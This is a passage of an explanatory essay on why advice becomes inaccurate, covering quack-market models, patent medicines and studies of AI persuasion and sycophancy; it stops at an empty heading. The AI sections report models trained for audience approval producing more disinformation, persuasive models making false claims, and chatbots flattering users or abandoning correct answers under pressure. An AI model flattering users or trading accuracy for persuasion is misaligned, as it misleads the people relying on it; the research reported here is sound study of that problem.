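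Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis fit this account. Rating complex mortgage securities had become a major business for the agencies, and many securities with top ratings later defaulted or were downgraded. But the agencies' models may also have badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. An agency that sincerely believed such a model would have given many of the same ratings as one that inflated them on purpose. Investors who saw only the ratings and the defaults could not easily tell which had happened.

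## Does competing for clients make advice less accurate?

Competition improves advice in some of the models described earlier, where rivals expose each other's failures or set prices that leave them no reason to cheat. In a similar model by Chen, Pan and Ding, doctors are never honest without rivals but can be when they compete on price. Such models usually assume that clients draw sensible conclusions from what they see, but many people choose an adviser simply by asking a friend how things turned out.

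### A market for quacks

*The Market for Quacks* (Spiegler, 2005) models healers whose treatments do nothing. Some patients recover anyway. Before choosing, each patient hears about one former client of each healer. If that client recovered, the patient assumes that the healer will cure him too. If not, he avoids that healer. He then goes to the cheapest healer whose former client recovered.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of patients recover on their own and that a cure is worth $100 to each patient. There are two healers, Mary and Tom. Of every 100 patients, 16 hear a good story only about Mary, 16 only about Tom, and 4 about both. The other 64 hear two bad stories and stay home.

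If Mary charges $100, she earns $1,600 from the 16 patients who have heard good things only about her. She can also win the 4 undecided patients by undercutting Tom. But she will never go below $80, because 20 patients at $80 bring in the same $1,600. Tom reasons the same way. Each would like to charge slightly less than the other, so in equilibrium they pick prices at random between $80 and $100. They earn $1,600 each on average, and their patients lose $3,200 in total.

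If more healers arrive, more patients hear at least one good story and buy a treatment. More patients also hear several good stories, so healers have to cut their prices to win those patients.

| Healers | Patients who buy a treatment | Average price | Average loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $100 | $20 |
| 2 | 36% | $89 | $32 |
| 5 | 67% | $61 | $41 |
| 10 | 89% | $30 | $27 |
| 20 | 99% | $6 | $6 |

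*Welfare in Markets where Consumers Rely on Word of Mouth* (Szech, 2011) similarly summarizes Spiegler's results as showing that patients may do worse as quacks are added to a small market, but recover their losses once there are many. Competition eventually makes the treatment cheap, but the treatment is still useless, and with 20 healers almost everybody buys it.

Spiegler's (2017) lecture slides, *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, apply the idea to forecasts. Sellers with no special skill predict the winners of horse races. A client recalls one past race and buys from the cheapest seller who got it right, unless his own free guess was also right. Suppose every race has ten equally good horses and a correct prediction is worth $100. If there is only one seller, he will have named the winner of the remembered race 10% of the time, and the client's own guess will have been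 wrong in 90% of those cases. So 9% of clients pay $100 for nothing, an average loss of $9 per client.

If there are ten sellers, each names a different horse, so in each race exactly one of them is right. They all charge $100, and the average loss rises to $90. With twenty sellers, each horse has two sellers backing it, and the price falls to zero.

These sellers give different advice from one another, whereas Caminada expected uninformed consultants to repeat the consensus. The results differ because of what clients notice. A consultant who fears blame is safest making the same mistake as everyone else, but a client who remembers one success rewards the seller who was right when the others were wrong. Spiegler suggests that professional fund management may resemble this market.

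The assumption that patients judge each healer by a single story is extreme, although Szech cites medical research in which patients often preferred personal stories to statistics even when they had both. Hearing more stories about a healer would also not be enough to correct the mistake. A patient who heard ten stories about Mary would learn that about two in ten of her clients recovered, but he would also have to ask about people who had stayed at home to learn that she made no difference.

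### Choosing to be a worse doctor

In *Becoming a bad doctor*, Szech (2011) models healers with real skill. Each doctor first chooses the probability that he will cure a patient, up to some maximum, and a higher probability costs him nothing. The doctors see each other's choices and then set their prices. Patients still judge each doctor by a single story.

Suppose there are two doctors, the best possible cure rate is 90%, and a cure is worth $100. The table gives each doctor's earnings per patient in the market, calculated with Szech's formula.

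| | Doctor B cures 90% | Doctor B cures 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A cures 90%** | $9 and $9 | $45 and $25 |
| **Doctor A cures 50%** | $25 and $45 | $25 and $25 |

If both doctors cure 90% of their patients, 81% of people hear good stories about both and choose the cheaper one, so prices can fall as low as $10. If B lets his cure rate drop to 50%, half of all patients hear a bad story about him. A then has so many patients to himself that he has no reason to charge less than $50. B can raise his prices too, so he earns $25 instead of $9 even though he treats fewer people.

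Szech proves that if the best possible cure rate is above 50% and doctors do not randomise their rates, one doctor offers the best rate and the others offer exactly 50%. If they all randomise in the same way, the average rate is below 75%. No doctor wants to publish his true rate, because patients who have heard a good story already believe he is certain to cure them.

She judges the result by the share of patients cured, since payments only move money from patients to doctors. The next table also shows what patients pay, again for a maximum of 90%.

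| Doctors | Patients cured | Average payment per patient | Average gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | $90 | −$9 |
| 2 | 71% | $70 | $0.50 |
| 5 | 58% | $18 | $40 |
| 10 | 54% | $1 | $53 |

By Szech's measure, one doctor is best. But he charges patients $100 for a 90% chance of a cure, more than it is worth to them. Each additional doctor lowers the average quality of treatment but lowers prices by more, so patients are better off financially even though fewer of them get well. When the highest possible cure rate is lower, a few doctors can cure more people than one, because more patients hear a good story and seek treatment. At a maximum of 60%, one doctor cures 36% of patients and two cure 44%. The best number is seven.

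Low quality is profitable in this model only because it softens price competition. If a regulator fixed the price, a higher cure rate would bring in more patients, so every doctor would choose the maximum.

In Szech's word-of-mouth paper, doctors cannot choose their skill and don't know exactly how good their rivals are. In one equilibrium, better doctors charge more. Patients who have heard several good stories pick the cheapest doctor, who is therefore the worst of those recommended to them. If skill is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the share of patients cured starts to fall once there are more than three doctors, and it approaches zero as their number grows. Other equilibria have the same profits but different cure rates, so this result depends on how doctors happen to set their prices, and on patients never taking a low price as a sign of low skill.

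Szech mentions financial advice and business consulting as markets where clients may rely on recommendations. She assumed that quality is free to isolate the effect of price competition. In practice, advisers have to pay for knowledge, which gives them another reason to offer less of it.

### Why patent medicines sold for so long

Patent medicines were bottled remedies sold as cures for anything from kidney disease to cancer, though few were patented. Americans bought them for about 150 years. Troesken (2010), in *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures*, calculated that annual spending per person rose 114-fold, from $0.39 in 1810 to $44.89 in 1939, in 2009 dollars. Income per person grew about fivefold over the same period.

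Spiegler's patients are fooled by lucky recoveries. Troesken shows that a sick person might go on buying even if he saw nothing but failures. In his model, the most that a patient will pay for a new medicine is

V / (κ + f^η),

where V is the value of a cure, f is the number of failures he has seen, κ is his medical knowledge and η measures how strongly failures discourage him. Suppose V is $500 and both κ and η are 1. He would pay $250 after one failure and $167 after two. After 3,000 failures he would still pay about 17 cents, so anyone who can sell a bottle for less than that has a customer. Albert Prescott, a chemistry professor, saw the same behaviour in 1881 and compared it to gambling on a lottery.

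Sellers could also make failures count for less. They published invented letters from grateful customers, which served the same purpose as lucky recoveries in Spiegler's model. They added laxatives or stimulants so that patients would feel an effect. They also sold the same mixture under new names, which let patients believe they had not tried it. Troesken expects more false advertising where η is low, because a seller then loses little when his product fails. After 100 failures, the patient above would pay $45 if η is 0.5, $4.95 if it is 1 and 5 cents if it is 2.

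Competition between brands did not drive out bad medicines. Most brands contained alcohol, sugar and some vegetable matter, so a patient whose remedy had failed usually switched to something very similar. The sellers shared a pool of customers that kept growing because nobody in it was cured, and a medicine that worked would have shrunk it. Honest doctors were at a disadvantage because they told some patients that no cure existed, and those patients could always find someone who said otherwise.

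Better science did not end the patent medicine trade either. The discovery that germs cause disease helped reduce deaths from infections such as typhoid, so more people lived long enough to develop the chronic illnesses that sellers claimed their medicines could cure.

Troesken considers several other explanations. For example, some of the medicines contained opium or a good deal of alcohol, and people may have bought them for that reason. The history still shows that a fairly competitive market can support useless products for generations. It is weaker evidence about whether fewer sellers would have been more honest, since the same customers would have faced the same false claims. Trustees are in a similar position to these patients when they dismiss a consultant after some bad years and hire another who reads the same reports.

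### Training AI to win customers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether AI systems become less truthful when their developers train them to win over an audience. Two small open-weight language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

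For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions of a message. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated twenty people, who each gave their thoughts on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model on the version that most of them preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think. Finally, the trained model competed against the untrained version on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for falsehoods and other problems.

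El and Zou report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In the elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The rise in sales means the audience chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time instead of 50%. That rise and the 14.0% come from different training methods, and the gain in votes and the rise in disinformation come from different models. The table pairs figures from the same model and uses text feedback throughout.

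| Setting and model | Wins against the untrained model | Problem | Messages with the problem, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| | | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| | | Encourages harm | 1.6% → 1.9% |
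| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| | | Encourages harm | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Some of the falsehoods were small. In one pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it reported 80 deaths when the article had said at least 78.

The extra falsehoods can't have produced most of the gains. In Llama's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by about three pitches in a thousand, while the win rate rose by 59 in a thousand. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would explain only about three of the 59 extra wins per thousand. Under the simpler training method, misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but the trained model sold no better, winning only 50.1% of the time. The falsehoods look more like a by-product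 of learning to write appealing pitches.

A simulated audience is a limited test, so El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches by Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the improvement in selling carried over to humans. But El and Zou did not train on human choices, and they point out that real customers can look things up and punish sellers who invent facts. Simulated customers never receive the watch case, so they can't find out that it isn't silicone. They may also prefer writing that resembles their own.

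The results were weaker with a second simulated audience, which El and Zou described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. On average across the models and training methods, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%. Disinformation rose by 9% on social media but did not change in the elections, and encouragement of harm fell by 6%.

### Persuading people about politics

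*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments with real people. Almost 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about a political issue, such as housing or immigration. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then used AI to check about 467,000 factual claims the models had made, and professional fact-checkers confirmed that the AI's ratings were reliable.

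The checker rated 81% of the claims as more true than false, but the changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

The researchers told the models to persuade in different ways, such as by telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling them to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. The next table shows how the instruction to provide facts and evidence affected accuracy in two OpenAI models.

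| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

A model that had to supply more facts apparently ran short of true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims were a side effect, as they seem to have been in El and Zou's experiment. Telling one model to make up information made its claims less accurate but did not make it more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims.

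The listeners neither rewarded nor punished falsehood, so anyone who only wants to persuade has little reason to put effort into being accurate.

### Outnumbering the experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and earned bonuses for changing minds. Nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems by about 13.

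The AI systems replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. To test whether speed and length mattered, the researchers made the AI write short messages and wait as long as a debater would. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage disappeared. The restricted AI did exactly as well as debaters who had spent another eight hours practising with a coaching tool built around the AI.

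Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped persuade people too. Listeners were barely more likely to think a persuader had made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned something from false claims just as often as from true ones.

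The number of claims is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The limit on the AI also made its messages shorter and slower, either of which might have given listeners more time to think of objections. According to the researchers' figures, the coached debaters matched the restricted AI with only four or five claims per conversation, so some of their claims must have been more persuasive.

A fast AI is not necessarily less accurate. Some models in this study made a smaller share of false claims than the human persuaders did, while others made a far larger share. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on listeners' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

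### Rivalry, training and volume

Advice can become less accurate because sellers have rivals, because they train themselves or their AI systems to persuade, or because they say more. These causes often occur together, but they would need different remedies.

Spiegler and Szech's models are about rivalry, because they show what happens as sellers are added. El and Zou's experiment is mostly about training, although they describe it as competition. Both pitches in each pair came from the same model, and the number of rivals never changed. A company with no competitors could train its sales assistant the same way to sell more watch cases, and would presumably get the same falsehoods. Radzevick and Moore's laboratory market, where competition made advisers more overconfident, is a cleaner test of rivalry.

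Training for persuasion does not always reduce accuracy. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods on open-weight models. Training a model to imitate conversations that had changed people's minds made its claims about 5 percentage points more accurate, but not significantly more persuasive. The other method generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This moved opinions by a further 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

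A developer's general training can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released nearly eight months apart, were thought to be the same size. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

An adviser who makes more claims will usually make more false ones, even at the same accuracy. In an average conversation in those experiments, the AI made 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about 0.9 false claims. In the most persuasive conditions it made 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or about 6.6. If accuracy had stayed at 16%, the AI would have made about 3.5 false claims, so the drop in accuracy accounts for the other three.

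The listener also heard about 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7. Whether he ends up better informed depends on whether he can tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones, and the 2026 results suggest he usually can't.

The volume of claims matters for human advisers too, because checking takes time. Suppose a pension consultant has time before a meeting either to check five claims or to collect twenty unchecked ones. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If the claims caused that gain, and trustees respond as the participants did, the consultant would move them about 4.5 points further by presenting the twenty unchecked claims. He could do this without knowing that any of them are wrong.

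## Do people choose advisers who agree with them?

Even after a consultant has persuaded the trustees, whether they hire him again may depend on how much he agrees with them. A similar issue arises with chatbots, because training them on users' approval can make them agree with users more. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found that none of the tests they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophantic answers. Several experiments have since measured this, and their results seem at first to conflict.

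### Agreement against criticism

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people. They used general requests for personal advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

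Overall, the models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

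Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. The table shows the effect of approval relative to disapproval.

| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel |
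|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the quarrel | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined quarrel. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

Despite this, people rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. They trusted the approving adviser more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

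These ratings show that people prefer approval to criticism, but not that they prefer flattery to a balanced answer. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, and found that people often took neutral replies as approval anyway.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem briefly with three unlabelled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. Afterwards, 54.6% said they most wanted to keep talking to the agreeable chatbot. These people were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

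The appeal lasted throughout a longer experiment, in which people had 12 conversations with the same chatbot over three weeks. Those with the agreeable chatbot felt more understood as the weeks went by, and they consistently found the conversations more helpful than people with the other chatbots did. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

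Ordinary models already lean towards agreement, so Ibrahim and colleagues used a second step to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. As a result, the experiment did not offer anyone an ordinary chatbot.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary chatbot with three modified versions. They told one to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user gave it new evidence or a good reason to change. They told another to be mildly sycophantic and the third to be strongly sycophantic. All four did about equally well on general knowledge questions. Naveed and Fain then tested how the versions responded when a user kept arguing for a different answer.

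| Version | Correct answers without pressure | Correct answers after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53% | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 54% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so results can only be compared within a column. The versions were about equally knowledgeable but differed greatly in how readily they gave way.

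Next, 200 people each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary chatbot. It also scored lowest of all the versions for respectfulness. It made people less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary chatbot.

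These participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers, because they never saw the accuracy test. Naveed and Fain also could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. Cheng and colleagues' first experiment provides some evidence on this, because it varied tone separately. A warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference to how people rated a reply's quality or how willing they were to return, whereas approval did. So a consultant who contradicts the trustees may not be able to make up for it by being friendly.

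### When agreement does not change the decision

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that advisers who agreed with people pulled them back from the direction they were already going, although we might expect the reverse if people like such advisers.

The 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as choosing how much to invest in shares, choosing how much money to give a stranger and predicting what a company would earn. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then made their final choice straight away, and for others they talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before choosing. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

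The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered people, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported their initial leaning. Yet talking to it moved people away from that leaning.

Without a chatbot, people who initially leaned towards a higher number chose numbers about 1.03 standard deviations above those chosen by people who leaned towards a lower one. The ordinary chatbot moved each group about 0.11 standard deviations towards the other, so the gap shrank by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments supported the person's initial leaning, and the gap stayed about the same as without a chatbot.

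One conversation shows how a chatbot can agree with someone and still discourage them. A participant was leaning towards taking on many paid counting jobs. The chatbot replied that more jobs could earn more money, but that repetitive tasks can feel longer than people expect. Someone who leans one way has probably already thought of the reasons for it, so one new objection may influence them more than several familiar arguments. The ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors on questions with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations.

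Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot on these decisions, and 82.3% expected it to push people further apart. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would bring people closer together and that sycophancy would work against this.

This result need not contradict the experiments on quarrels, because the comparisons are different. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic adviser with no adviser, while Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic adviser with a critical one. For example, someone's willingness to apologise might be 4 out of 7 before she asks for advice. If approval leaves it at 4 and criticism would raise it to 5, she will be 20% less willing to apologise after approval than after criticism, even though the approval changed nothing.

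The topic also matters. A chatbot can use its own knowledge to answer a question about shares, but when asked about a quarrel it has only the user's side of the story. Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so these users may have heard few objections that were new to them. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is at stake.

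### More agreement than usual

Even if people dislike criticism, a developer or consultant might gain nothing by agreeing with them more than advisers already do. After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants to rate the chatbot and say whether they wanted the same one again. Participants had a small chance of getting their choice. The table shows how two changes affected their answers.

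| Change | Usefulness (1–5) | Enjoyment (1–5) | Want the same chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sycophantic instructions | −0.07 | −0.03 | −1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o | +0.18 | +0.12 | +5.3 points |

People penalized extra sycophancy very little, and the drop in people wanting the same chatbot again could be due to chance. The newer model made more difference, which suggests that people reward some kinds of improvement, although they may have liked the model's style as much as its knowledge.

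In Naveed and Fain's experiment, neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the ordinary chatbot on respect, satisfaction or trust. But only about 50 people used each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

A real product provides some evidence on the other side. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

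Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users, comparing their reactions with those of other users. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. The users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the version had won because people came back to it more often, and that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

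This suggests that users in 2025 wanted more agreement than they were getting. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and users may have liked those changes instead.

The withdrawal is not good evidence that users disliked the flattery either. OpenAI says it acted on early usage and internal signals, but does not say whether people used ChatGPT less. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update had added training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

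### AI advisers and human ones

Clients can also choose between an AI and a person. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object that Cheng and colleagues took most of their human advice from Reddit, where people like to argue. For a fairer comparison, Maier and Wong's team had AI and human advisers discuss the same decision under similar instructions.

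Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The AI affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. AI advisers therefore seem to be more agreeable than ordinary people, not just more agreeable than Reddit users.

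Participants rated the AI much higher than the human advisers for trustworthiness, rationality and quality of advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more. But besides being more agreeable, the AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for human advisers, and was more likely to give facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. Comparing advisers of the same kind gives better evidence that agreement appeals to people. Among both AI and human advisers, people thought the more agreeable ones were less manipulative (a correlation of about −0.4), although people may also have seen more agreement in advisers they already liked.

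The AI seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was talking to. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how much to donate, it chose the full £97 in all 20 trials. But in conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested.

Although people rated the AI much higher than the human adviser, it had no clear effect on donations. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but these differences could be due to chance.

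### Have models already reached the limit?

These results could be compatible if people reward agreement only up to a point and current models are already near it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this may be the case, and call the amount of validation that users like best the "bliss point".

There is good reason to expect such a limit, because praise means less from an adviser who praises everything. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' posts about ChatGPT, describes people who no longer knew which of its answers to believe because it would validate any position.

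A simple curve shows how the idea fits the experiments. Let agreement run from 0 to 100, and let s be an assistant's position on that scale. If users like 65 best, and dislike an assistant more the further it is from 65, we could measure its lost appeal as

(s − 65)² / 100.

The positions in the table are invented.

| Assistant | Agreement, s | Appeal lost |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 20 | 20.3 |
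| Neutral | 50 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary | 62 | 0.1 |
| Very sycophantic | 77 | 1.4 |

Users with these tastes would much prefer a sycophantic assistant to a critical one, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. They would also choose it over a neutral one, as most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did, even though it agrees with them more than they would like. But they would like the ordinary assistant slightly better than the very sycophantic one. In this example, the experiments get different results only because they compare different parts of the same curve.

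Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the deliberately sycophantic chatbot. Sycophancy did not clearly increase among models released from 2024 to early 2026. This is consistent with companies having found the level that users like, but they may be limiting sycophancy for other reasons, such as the embarrassment of April 2025.

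The evidence that appeal peaks, rather than levelling off, is thin. It rests mainly on the small drop in ratings in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and Naveed and Fain's results fit either pattern equally well. If there is a peak, a company that made its chatbot more sycophantic beyond that point would lose customers, but if appeal only levels off, the company couldn't tell from its sales that it should stop.

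The drop may also have happened because people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful, since it gave them fewer new things to consider. The chatbots in that experiment usually replied in about two sentences, which left little room for objections once they had supported the user. People might still have welcomed more praise if the replies had contained the same information.

Users can only object to flattery that they notice. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people easily distinguished highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), where people used chatbots for a technical task, most of the 24 participants could not tell the two kinds apart. AI models rarely tell users outright that they are right, and often approve in neutral, academic language (Stanford, 2026). When one user asked whether it was wrong to pretend to a girlfriend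 for two years that they were unemployed, a model answered that this seemed to come from a "genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. If people reject only obvious flattery, a chatbot that hides its agreement better could flatter them well beyond the supposed limit.

The limit probably also varies from person to person. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) looks at why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for health and relationship advice. Some participants complained that chatbots were "pandering" or "too pro-me", while others valued the validation, often because they had few people to support them. Even if people on average want about as much validation as models already offer, a large group could want more, and a company could make money by selling it to them.

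The idea of a limit is therefore most convincing for practical decisions, where people want information as well as support. It is mostly a guess for personal advice, because neither Cheng and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one.

If pension trustees have similar tastes, a consultant who agrees with them about as much as his rivals do would gain little by agreeing more. Knowledge could still give him some advantage. An informed consultant can start with what is right about the trustees' plan and then raise the objection his research found, much as the ordinary chatbot did with the counting jobs. An uninformed consultant has no such objection, although he could make one up.

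### Field data that would settle it

These experiments lasted between a few minutes and three weeks, and none of the participants paid for the advice. A company that sells a chatbot could run a much better test. It could randomly assign customers to versions of the same model that differ only in how much they agree with the customer, some less than the current version and some more, and see who renews over the following year.

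If models already agree with people as much as people like, renewals should be highest near the current level of agreement and fall with either more or less. If renewals level off as agreement increases, extra agreement neither gains nor loses them. If renewals keep rising, current models haven't reached the point where more agreement stops helping, and competition will push companies towards more sycophancy.

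The company would have to look at personal, practical and factual questions separately. It should also include a version that disagrees warmly and one that agrees coldly, to find out whether customers are paying for agreement or for tone.

Suppose extra sycophancy really lowers the share of people who want the same chatbot again by 1.5 percentage points, from about 65%. By the standard formula, the test would need roughly 16,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Conlon and Schwardmann had about 4,500 answers per version. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily find enough people.

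Renewals would show which advisers people pay for, but not whether people leave an agreeable adviser after learning he was wrong. To test this, the company could follow customers who asked about something whose result would be known a few months later, such as a tax claim or an exam. If those who had received agreeable but wrong advice cancelled more often after seeing the result, reputation would be limiting sycophancy, at least where clients learn how things turned out.

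The Canadian data described earlier could also help, because they include clients who had to change advisers. When the firm picked the replacement, some clients would have ended up by chance with an adviser who disagreed with how they were already investing. Comparing how often these clients left with how often clients left when the new adviser agreed with them would show how much more likely clients are to leave a human adviser who contradicts them.

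## What makes uninformed advice unprofitable

In the opening calculation, an informed adviser earns n_I(p − c) and an uninformed one earns n_U(p − k) − dV. To make uninformed advice unprofitable, a measure has to change one of these terms: the number of clients (n), the price (p), the cost of being informed (c) or seeming informed (k), the chance that clients find out (d), or what the adviser then loses (V). Making advisers liable for bad advice worked best in the laboratory, but it requires a court that can tell the advice was bad. The measures below are for clients who can't rely on a court to do this.

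### Testing the adviser on familiar ground

One way to catch uninformed advisers is the test Caminada imagined, in which clients check an adviser on the part of the field they know. A reader from a small country, for example, can judge a magazine on world politics by what it writes about that country. This raises d, the chance of finding out that an adviser is uninformed, and clients don't have to wait for results.

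Advisers can prepare by learning what their clients know, but that takes work, so the test also raises k. How much it raises k depends on whether the adviser can predict the questions. Suppose the trustees of a pension fund ask about three topics picked at random, and their consultant has prepared 80% of the topics they might pick. He has a 49% chance of meeting at least one he hasn't prepared, about twice the 24% at which ignorance stopped being profitable in the opening example. To get below 24%, he would have to prepare more than 91% of the topics. By then he has done much of an informed adviser's work, and the rise in k has lowered the threshold below 24%.

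An uninformed adviser is almost safe if he can guess the three topics in advance. A board of an actuary, a builder and a doctor is therefore harder to prepare for than a board of three accountants.

Caminada offers an argument and some anecdotes, but no data. The experiment by Agnew and colleagues suggests that the test could mislead trustees, since people who liked an adviser's answers on easy topics went on to trust him on hard ones. A consultant who fails the test is badly informed about something, but one who passes may only have prepared for it, and the trustees may then trust him more than they did before.

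### Asking a second adviser

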